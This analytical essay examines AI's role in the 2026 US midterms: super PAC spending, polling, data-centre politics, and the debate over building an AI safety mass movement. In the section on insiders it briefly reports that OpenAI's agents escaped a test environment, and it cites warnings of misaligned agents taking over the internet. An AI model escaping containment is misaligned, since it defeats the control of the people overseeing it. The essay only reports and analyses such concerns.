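The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Lasher telling both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry gained little from defeating Bores.

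Some safety advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had about $15 million of support, which could explain his rise just as well.

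Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It backed the losing candidates in three competitive races: Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint for the House in Montana and Laurie Buckhout for the House in North Carolina. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, in an uncompetitive race. By late October, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

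Public First's results differed by party. Gage names four Democrats it supported who won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Another, Scott Singer, lost a Florida House race to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

Party mattered far more than which side of the AI debate had paid for the adverts. Democrats supported by either the safety network or the industry network won. If voters had been choosing candidates by their position on AI, Republicans with safety backing should have done better than those with industry backing, but most Republicans supported by either network lost.

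### How polls produced both 1% and 56%

Before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, compared polls that made voters pick a single issue. Almost nobody picked AI. Yet in the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The polls don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different:

| Poll | Task for voters | Share |
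|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Freely name the "most important" issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | Pick what drove their vote | 1% AI |
| NBC, October | Pick the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick "the most important problem facing the US today" | 3% AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" factor |

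Voters who can pick only one issue must choose between AI and everything else, including the cost of living and healthcare. In the exit poll, a voter could call AI a major factor and say the same about five other issues. Both percentages can be correct if, out of 100 voters, 56 call AI and data centres a major factor, but three of those 56 consider data centres the most important issue and the other 53 care more about something else.

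Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave the 1% figure at an event and called AI "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The 56% figure doesn't measure whether anyone changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If both candidates opposed data centres, such a voter could honestly call the issue a major factor and still vote Republican.

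The lower figures could also underestimate AI's influence because a voter who blames data centres for her electricity bill may tell a pollster that the cost of living decided her vote. *Reason* argues that anger about data centres fed a broader anger about prices. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, report that the cost of living was the top motive among 3,000 midterm voters surveyed. They also list healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran as leading influences, but not AI.

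Even a few voters can decide a close race. In Ohio's Senate election, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican Jon Husted by 50% to 45%, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). If 1% of voters switched from Husted to Brown because of AI, the margin moved by two points, too little to change the result. If 3% switched, it moved by six points, just enough to change it. However, many people who care strongly about AI were presumably going to vote for Brown anyway, so they would not count as switchers.

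Guardrails Action, an advocacy group linked to Guardrails Alliance, found what look like much larger effects when it surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who took money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

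Few voters crossed party lines for any reason. In ABC's national voter poll, 6% of Republicans voted for a Democratic House candidate, and 2% of Democrats voted for a Republican. Not every race offered a strong opponent of AI companies, so this doesn't prove that the Guardrails respondents misjudged how they would vote. But they were imagining a race in which they knew nothing about the candidates except their positions on AI.

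### Whether the populists defeated 11 candidates

The populist groups say all 11 candidates they targeted lost, but Husted is on both groups' lists, so they targeted 10 people. Nine of the 10 were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, describes the result as the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century, with 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats.

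If each of the 10 targets had an 80% chance of losing without any populist spending, all 10 would have lost about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If each had a 90% chance, all 10 would have lost about 35% of the time. These figures may be too low because they treat the races as unrelated, whereas a national landslide affects many races at once. If this landslide raised each target's chance of losing to 95%, all 10 would have lost about 60% of the time.

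The groups also chose whom to attack, mostly candidates in competitive races. Industry groups, by contrast, can improve their win record by supporting favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Husted's defeat is particularly hard to credit to the populist groups. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, 16 times what Tomorrow Together had announced for all its races. Husted lost despite that spending, so a few million dollars on the other side probably didn't decide the race.

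Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles was the only Democrat among the targets. A Democratic landslide can't explain why he lost, so his defeat is better evidence for the populists than the other nine defeats. Still, a single incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

Researchers could test the claim by matching each Republican target with similar Republicans the groups did not target. If the targets did 12 points worse than in their previous election and the others did 10 points worse, the campaigns might account for the two-point difference. If both did 10 points worse, the spending probably had little effect, however many targets were defeated.

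### South Carolina and the defeated incumbents

South Carolina's Senate race is the populists' best example. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, ran adverts calling Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) says the adverts portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data centre than about reducing living costs. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent a reported $4.8 million supporting Graham, but she lost in one of the biggest surprises of the night.

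The spending may have backfired by giving Andrews an example of the influence she was attacking. The amount is uncertain. Press reports put it at $4.8 million, but Gage found only $3.2 million in federal filings by November 6. By December 1, Transformer had traced $2.51 million to one of the two super PACs, Building the Future, which had spent nothing on any other candidate.

But people discuss this race because its result was surprising, and Democrats also won surprising victories elsewhere, including a Senate seat in Texas by 12 points. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. The issue may have helped in all these places, or unhappiness with Trump may have been enough to win them. In Texas, Governor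 Greg Abbott had become more sceptical of data centres before he lost, so the candidates differed less on the issue than they might have.

Newsweek tried to answer the question for the whole country by scoring every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were boosters, and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. But it didn't compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, which that conclusion requires. For example, suppose 160 of 200 House Republicans running again were boosters, and supporting AI had no effect on the results, so that a fifth of boosters and a fifth of the others lost. Boosters would still make up 32 of the 40 losers.

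The article also gets a Senate percentage wrong, saying that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. The correct figure is 40%, and Newsweek seems to have reached 60% by adding Graham, who was on the list because of the donations she attracted.

Other evidence seems to show the opposite. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer distinguished them. Hashim and colleagues give this some support, noting that a Trump-backed super PAC had attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres.

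Campaigns' choices about where to advertise are at least as likely an explanation. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), from a group that campaigns against Big Tech, found adverts on technology in every toss-up governor's race and 86% of toss-up Senate races. A Democrat who constantly mentions data centres in a toss-up race may win by less than one who never mentions them in a safe seat, but the adverts did not necessarily cause the difference. Only a comparison of similar races, or an experiment that showed the adverts to randomly chosen voters, could separate the effect of the adverts from that of the closeness of the race.

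Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes the most careful case that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. It draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults by political scientists, in which 65% opposed a local data centre, as did 52% of Republicans. The political scientists suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their defeats. This is plausible, especially since NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. But that poll was conducted for Climate Power, a campaign group, and a lead on an issue doesn't show how many people voted because of it.

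### What the adverts said about AI

Tech Oversight found paid campaign adverts with messages about technology in 136 races between July and October, including 17 Senate races. Democratic campaigns used these messages over four times as often as Republican ones. The most common adverts tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said Big Tech's data centres were raising people's bills.

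The Democrats' House campaign committee promoted the same combination. In almost half of the key battleground districts, its public guidance for outside groups mentioned AI and data centres, often to attack Republicans for backing an $80 billion tax break for developers. Unlike most messages about extinction, this framing has a culprit and a cost that voters already notice.

This framing was clearly the most popular with campaigns, but nobody has published a test showing that it won more votes than the alternatives. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have bought these adverts unless careful testing had shown that they worked. That is a reasonable argument, since campaigns do test messages before spending heavily. But they also copy each other, and strategists from both parties told the New York Post shortly before the election that attacks on data centres were performing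 poorly.

AI's share of advertising is also uncertain. Tech Oversight cites an estimate of $60 million for all adverts about AI and holding technology companies accountable. Newsweek says Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on adverts against data centres alone. The first figure should include the second, so the two sources must have counted differently, perhaps because one included the full cost of adverts that mentioned data centres only briefly.

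Nobody seems to have counted how many adverts mentioned catastrophic risk. Tech Oversight mentions that some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but it searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", not "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control". Its collection would include an advert about extinction only if the advert also used one of the searched terms or was found some other way, so there could be more such adverts than the examples suggest.

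In at least one campaign advert, which ran in Montana, the well-known AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said "This is the existential crisis of our time" and called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve themselves.

El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost even though a pro-AI group spent about $1 million supporting him. So a candidate in an important race could demand a ban three weeks before the election without ruining his party's chances. That doesn't mean the demand won him votes, since Democrats who talked only about electricity bills were also winning.

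### What the results mean for a cross-party strategy

Public First's strategy was to give both parties a stake in AI safety. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (2026) describes Ricketts, whom Public First supported early, as an outspoken advocate of AI safety. He won, but he also had the support of $13.5 million in cryptocurrency money, so it is hard to tell whether his advocacy of AI safety helped him.

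The defeat of most of the other Republicans is equally weak evidence that safety money hurt them. Republicans with industry money lost as well, and any group that backs candidates in both parties will see many of them lose in a landslide. The results do show that safety money can't protect a Republican in a bad year for the party. Candidates who were considering breaking with Trump on AI in return for that money may now find the offer less attractive.

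The populist groups have a different strategy. Gage says they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. That is a good way to mobilise Democrats, but it gives Republicans a reason to treat AI safety as their opponents' cause. The two strategies can conflict even within one race. Public First supported Ricketts, while one of the adverts Tech Oversight collected attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

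A cross-party alliance in Congress is also harder to build on data centres than on safety. In Newsweek's scorecard, Republican and Democratic lawmakers scored similarly on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres, where a higher score means more support, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters are less divided than lawmakers on data centres, so a local campaign can win support from both parties more easily than a bill in Congress can.

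Democrats can't pass strict AI rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least six Republican senators, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans may have their own reasons to act. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer says the party should write Trump's voluntary September accord into law before 2028. Such a law would be far weaker than the ban El-Sayed wants, but Republicans could support it more easily because it would be based on Trump's own accord.

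## The dispute over building a mass movement

Candidates in the midterms talked about AI mostly as a cause of high bills and corruption. The policy writer Anton Leicht had expected public campaigning to shift this way. In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that advocates who organised the public would lose control of the movement and damage the quieter work insiders were already doing. His critics answer that this work was failing. Since then, some campaigns have shifted much as he predicted, while the insiders have won promises but no federal law on catastrophic risk.

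### Whether anyone could steer a movement

Leicht thinks the technical argument about losing control of AI would persuade few people to join a mass movement, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These recruits would commit to a simple message and a specific demand, and would feel betrayed if either changed later.

But good AI safety policy, in his view, has to keep changing. A movement formed in 2023 might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as giving them more computing power while they work on an answer, so a limit on training alone would miss much of the danger. Thousands of volunteers who have marched for a threshold would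 probably be slower than a specialist to drop it once it was outdated.

Supporters would also struggle to tell whether they were succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall from 10% to 8%. Some apparent victories could make things worse. If public pressure stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, the company might go on using it internally, where outsiders would know less about it.

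This objection is stronger against detailed rules than against a halt, which PauseAI has demanded since 2023. A ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on how many calculations a training run uses. But a court can't enforce a ban until someone defines superintelligence, and the definition in Sanders and Casar's bill may already cover today's best models. A simple demand helps keep a movement united partly because supporters can leave the hardest questions to whoever drafts the law.

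Leicht also predicted that more popular causes would take over the movement and turn it into an "everything bagel of populist commitments". This has largely happened to Humans First, which now campaigns mainly against data centres. Sanders is evidence against the prediction, since he talks mostly about workers and billionaires yet put a ban on superintelligence at the centre of a bill.

John Sherman, who briefly worked for the Center for AI Safety, accepts the risk of drift. He told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and that people who refuse to take them are getting nowhere. Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, thinks the issues are more closely related than they look. He calls data centres and lost jobs symptoms, and says the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate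 power in their companies.

McCoy's diagnosis is better suited to building a populist movement than to explaining the risk. If an accountable public laboratory built superintelligence, billionaires would have less power, but the system could still escape control. His argument about timing is stronger. He says Congress will deal with AI regardless, and the organised groups that take part will shape the law. If safety advocates stay away, other groups will push their cause aside without having to capture a movement.

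### Whether a movement costs experts their credibility

Leicht thinks organising could also make existing public opinion less useful. His example is the Senate's rejection of the ten-year ban on state AI laws. He argues that senators took opposition to the ban seriously because it looked spontaneous. A politician cares little about the votes of 5,000 activists and much more about whether they speak for a larger public. If a donor recruited all 5,000, the politician learns very little about public opinion from them, and may begin to doubt people whom nobody recruited.

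Critics used the origins of Humans First against it, but their suspicion doesn't seem to have extended to everyone else who dislikes AI. Months after the accusations began, candidates in both parties were turning against data centres, and voters favoured limiting them in nearly every local contest. Politicians can look at polls and election results, which donors can't easily fake, as well as letters from activists.

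Leicht also wants to protect the experts who brief officials. Few people outside the field can tell one AI safety group from another, so he expects the excesses of the loudest groups to hurt the reputation of all of them. Research on protest supports him only in part. Transformer reports that Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads, annoyed the public and later said it had not achieved its goals. Yet Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes.

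Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, provided the public sees the two as separate. He doubts the public would see them that way when the same donors may fund both the protesters and the policy institutes. Violence such as the attack on Altman's home could do far more damage than a blocked road, but more than a thousand AI company employees still asked the government in July for ways to slow AI down.

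He recommends narrow organisations that each speak for a particular group, rather than a movement. He praises Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could organise over copyright in the same way, and workers over jobs. Because each organisation would focus on one issue, other causes would find it hard to take over, but few of these organisations would ever ask for limits on superintelligence.

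### Whether public attention produces bad laws

In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that public attention can harm AI policy even if nobody captures the movement. Leicht predicts that once many voters care about AI, they will blame it for rising unemployment whether or not AI is responsible, and politicians will attach it to their existing agendas. Support for AI rules will then depend more on the economy than on the danger AI poses.

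Leicht thinks disagreement within a coalition matters little when the aim is to stop something. Artists in Nashville and listeners to Bannon's show could help defeat the ban on state laws without agreeing on what should replace it, but a coalition that wants to write a law has to agree on its contents. Leicht considers Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data centre moratorium an ineffective version of a bad idea. He also thinks international treaties need careful negotiation that public pressure disrupts.

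He therefore wants industry and safety groups to use their political money to keep the most delicate subjects out of public debate until about the next presidential election. He admits that he loses sleep over the objection that this is undemocratic, but he argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result afterwards.

That is a good answer when voters can undo a mistake, as when one Congress sets a tax badly and the next changes it. But if quiet negotiation produces a weak rule and a company then loses control of a superintelligence, no later election will fix that. People have a claim to be heard before somebody risks their lives. Amodei (2026), who heads a leading lab, accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "society must have a say" in how people use AI. A right to be heard doesn't settle whether donors should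 pay to build a movement, but it is a reason not to pay to keep the subject quiet.

Keeping AI risk out of mass politics may not be possible. *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunist political force will build a professional movement around banning AI. The essay gives three reasons. First, "Ban it" is an easier slogan than a call for careful regulation. Second, two groups of mostly worried people already make up 45% of the British population and lack only a party to vote for. Third, nobody has explained to the public why companies should build something that might take people's jobs or kill them.

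The author expects these voters to mobilise instantly. That looks wrong so far, since PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people. A ban is also less popular than the essay implies, because most American voters prefer mandatory standards when pollsters offer both. An opportunist could still win votes by promising a ban, as many people dislike AI companies and few would vote to defend them.

The essay compares such a ban to Prohibition, which the United States repealed after 13 years. A ban on AI that voters supported out of anger at a few billionaires might last no longer, and superintelligence would be just as dangerous when the ban ended.

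### AlgorithmWatch's objection to long-term risk

Leicht fears that near-term causes will crowd out catastrophic risk. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, fears the reverse. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how effective altruists and longtermists argue about them. They define longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

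Müller and Spielkamp criticise an argument that multiplies the number of possible future lives by a small reduction in the chance of extinction. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, a research grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people alive today, and more than any hospital could save. Müller and Spielkamp reply that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, so the estimates are personal judgements that look like science. They also object that the calculation leaves out human rights because rights are hard to multiply. They add that this reasoning suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and appear responsible without answering for the harm their products do now.

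Critics are right that counting people not yet born can justify almost anything, but campaigners don't need to count them. AI scientists' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, applied to the eight billion people alive today, gives 400 million expected deaths. That estimate is also an opinion, but even if it were ten times too high, the expected deaths would still number 40 million, which is enough to justify strict rules.

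Müller and Spielkamp also say that people discuss superintelligence as if it were inevitable, so citizens never get to ask whether they want it. This is a fair complaint about executives who promise to build it, but it doesn't apply to PauseAI or MIRI, which want governments to prevent it.

### The nuclear freeze

Americans have run a mass campaign against a catastrophe before. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks that each side was complying. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze and disarmament. Ten states voted on freeze proposals that year, and nine passed them. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

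The resolution had no legal force. Within weeks the House voted to fund the new MX missile, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Some historians give the movement part of the credit because it pressured Reagan to negotiate, though Gorbachev's rise to power may have mattered more.

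This history gives little support to Leicht's fear that a movement will drift, since the campaign kept one demand for years. It fits his worry about bad policy better, because politicians could satisfy the public with a symbolic vote and keep buying missiles. The campaign also won nine states out of ten without producing a law, which may be relevant to opponents of data centres.

The nuclear freeze was easier to define and check than a halt to superintelligence would be. Two governments controlled nearly all the weapons and could count missile silos by satellite, whereas private companies build AI and satellite images can't reveal what a model is able to do. Voters also knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima, and the bomb, unlike AI, was not a tool they might use at work.

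### Climate protest

The climate movement grew even faster. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts how Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 led to strikes by millions of students. After Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London in 2019, the British Parliament adopted the language of a "climate emergency". That June it changed its legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero.

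The Committee on Climate Change, an independent advisory body, worked out that target by calculating what Britain could achieve. Ministers had asked it to study the question in October 2018, before the largest protests. The protests probably made the committee's answer harder for politicians to reject. Worldwide, the results are much poorer. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2018, though they might have risen further without the protests.

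Climate campaigners had a yearly measure of progress, which Leicht says AI safety lacks. They could also settle for partial success, because every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air helps a little. By contrast, a ban on superintelligence might achieve almost nothing if one capable developer ignored it.

AI campaigners may also have much less time than the British abolitionists, whose example gives PauseAI's Joseph Miller hope. Transformer points out that 20 years passed between the founding of the abolitionists' committee in 1787 and the law against the slave trade. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

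### What insiders obtained in 2026

Supporters of a mass movement say that working from the inside failed. It did produce some results. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited leading researchers and inspired similar bodies abroad, and safety advocates helped get testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But by late 2025, Transformer reported, the EU was about to weaken and delay the Act, and Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

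In 2026 the insiders became much more alarmed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, a much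 smaller request than slowing it now.

On September 12, Amodei made the larger request, asking labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on limits to unchecked AI progress, and governments to try to coordinate with China. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk supported the direction of his proposal. The White House accord followed on September 29, but its commitments were voluntary.

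On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block training or releases, and that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

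The waiting period could slow AI more than a review before release would, because the delays can add up. Suppose a company needs six months to build each model and can't start without help from the last one. Three models would take 18 months, or about 27 with a 90-day wait before each. The delay would be smaller if the company could do much of the work without the newest model.

So far the insiders have mostly won voluntary action. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by six weeks. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Populists have done no better in Congress, which has not passed Sanders's ban.

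### Why company leaders are easy targets

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him saying that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed any system of government approval. He thought product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, was enough.

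The word "cartel" is effective because competitors who agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise prices. An agreement to slow AI could look similar, whatever its purpose. But a lab that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and lawsuits after the fact could not remedy an extinction.

In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. He argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that small firms could not afford. For example, $10 million of audits would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. The strength of the charge depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei proposes rules for frontier AI, so Congress could exempt most small firms. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter,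 which the law would not cover with such an exemption.

People who want stricter rules are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his September proposals benefited Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Karpf compares evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. He says supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it.

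In his November plan, Amodei answers part of this by asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory. He also wrote that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas and should not weaken liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Meanwhile, Anthropic had made itself harder to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the company had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, but then put forward a bill that would have done so and later backed away from parts of it. Officials also complained that Amodei met Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company says it briefed the White House once its reviews were complete.

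A populist can attack these executives without knowing any of those details. An executive who gets rich building a product that he warns could cause a catastrophe gives the populist both a grievance and a culprit. He seems to be protecting his market if he asks for rules, and reckless if he opposes them. Democratic representative Ro Khanna told Curi that "billionaires" could not be trusted to keep people safe. Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary".

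OpenAI is an even easier target. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the pro-industry super PAC, before joining Altman in November in calling for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits might still be a good idea, since a rule can protect the public even if it also benefits the company that proposed it.

### Dividing the work between the public and experts

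Some people who disagree about movements could accept a division of labour, in which the public makes politicians deal with AI and experts write the rules. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's mix of groups works because the groups agree on an overall goal. Leicht makes a related argument to companies, advising them to accept moderate rules now because, if they refuse, safety advocates will turn to populists who could do the industry far more harm.

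Leicht's advice works only if the threat of a ban is believable. Suppose companies see a 10% chance that Congress will pass a ban that would cost them $500 billion. They should then accept any rule that removes that chance and costs them less than $50 billion. If nobody is campaigning for a ban, they have much less reason to accept any rule. Quiet negotiators therefore benefit from the public pressure that Leicht doesn't want anyone to organise.

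Companies gain from a compromise only if it ends the campaign, and the experts who negotiate it can't call off people who consider superintelligence blasphemous. Other supporters could leave once they had won cheaper electricity or safer chatbots. The negotiators would then lose their leverage before they negotiated rules for the most powerful models.

Trust could be even harder to build. Many AI safety experts have worked for the labs or taken money from the labs' investors, and a movement that blames a self-serving elite may count these experts as part of it. Britain's net zero target avoided some of this problem because Parliament had set up the advisory committee in 2008, long before the protests, and because voters could understand the target without following the calculations. Congress has not created a comparable committee for AI.

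Campaigners could still insist on a test that anyone can apply to a bill, such as whether it bars a company from using a new model to build the next one until independent examiners have approved the new model. They would have to trust the examiners to judge the model, but they could check for themselves whether the requirement was still in the bill after negotiations.
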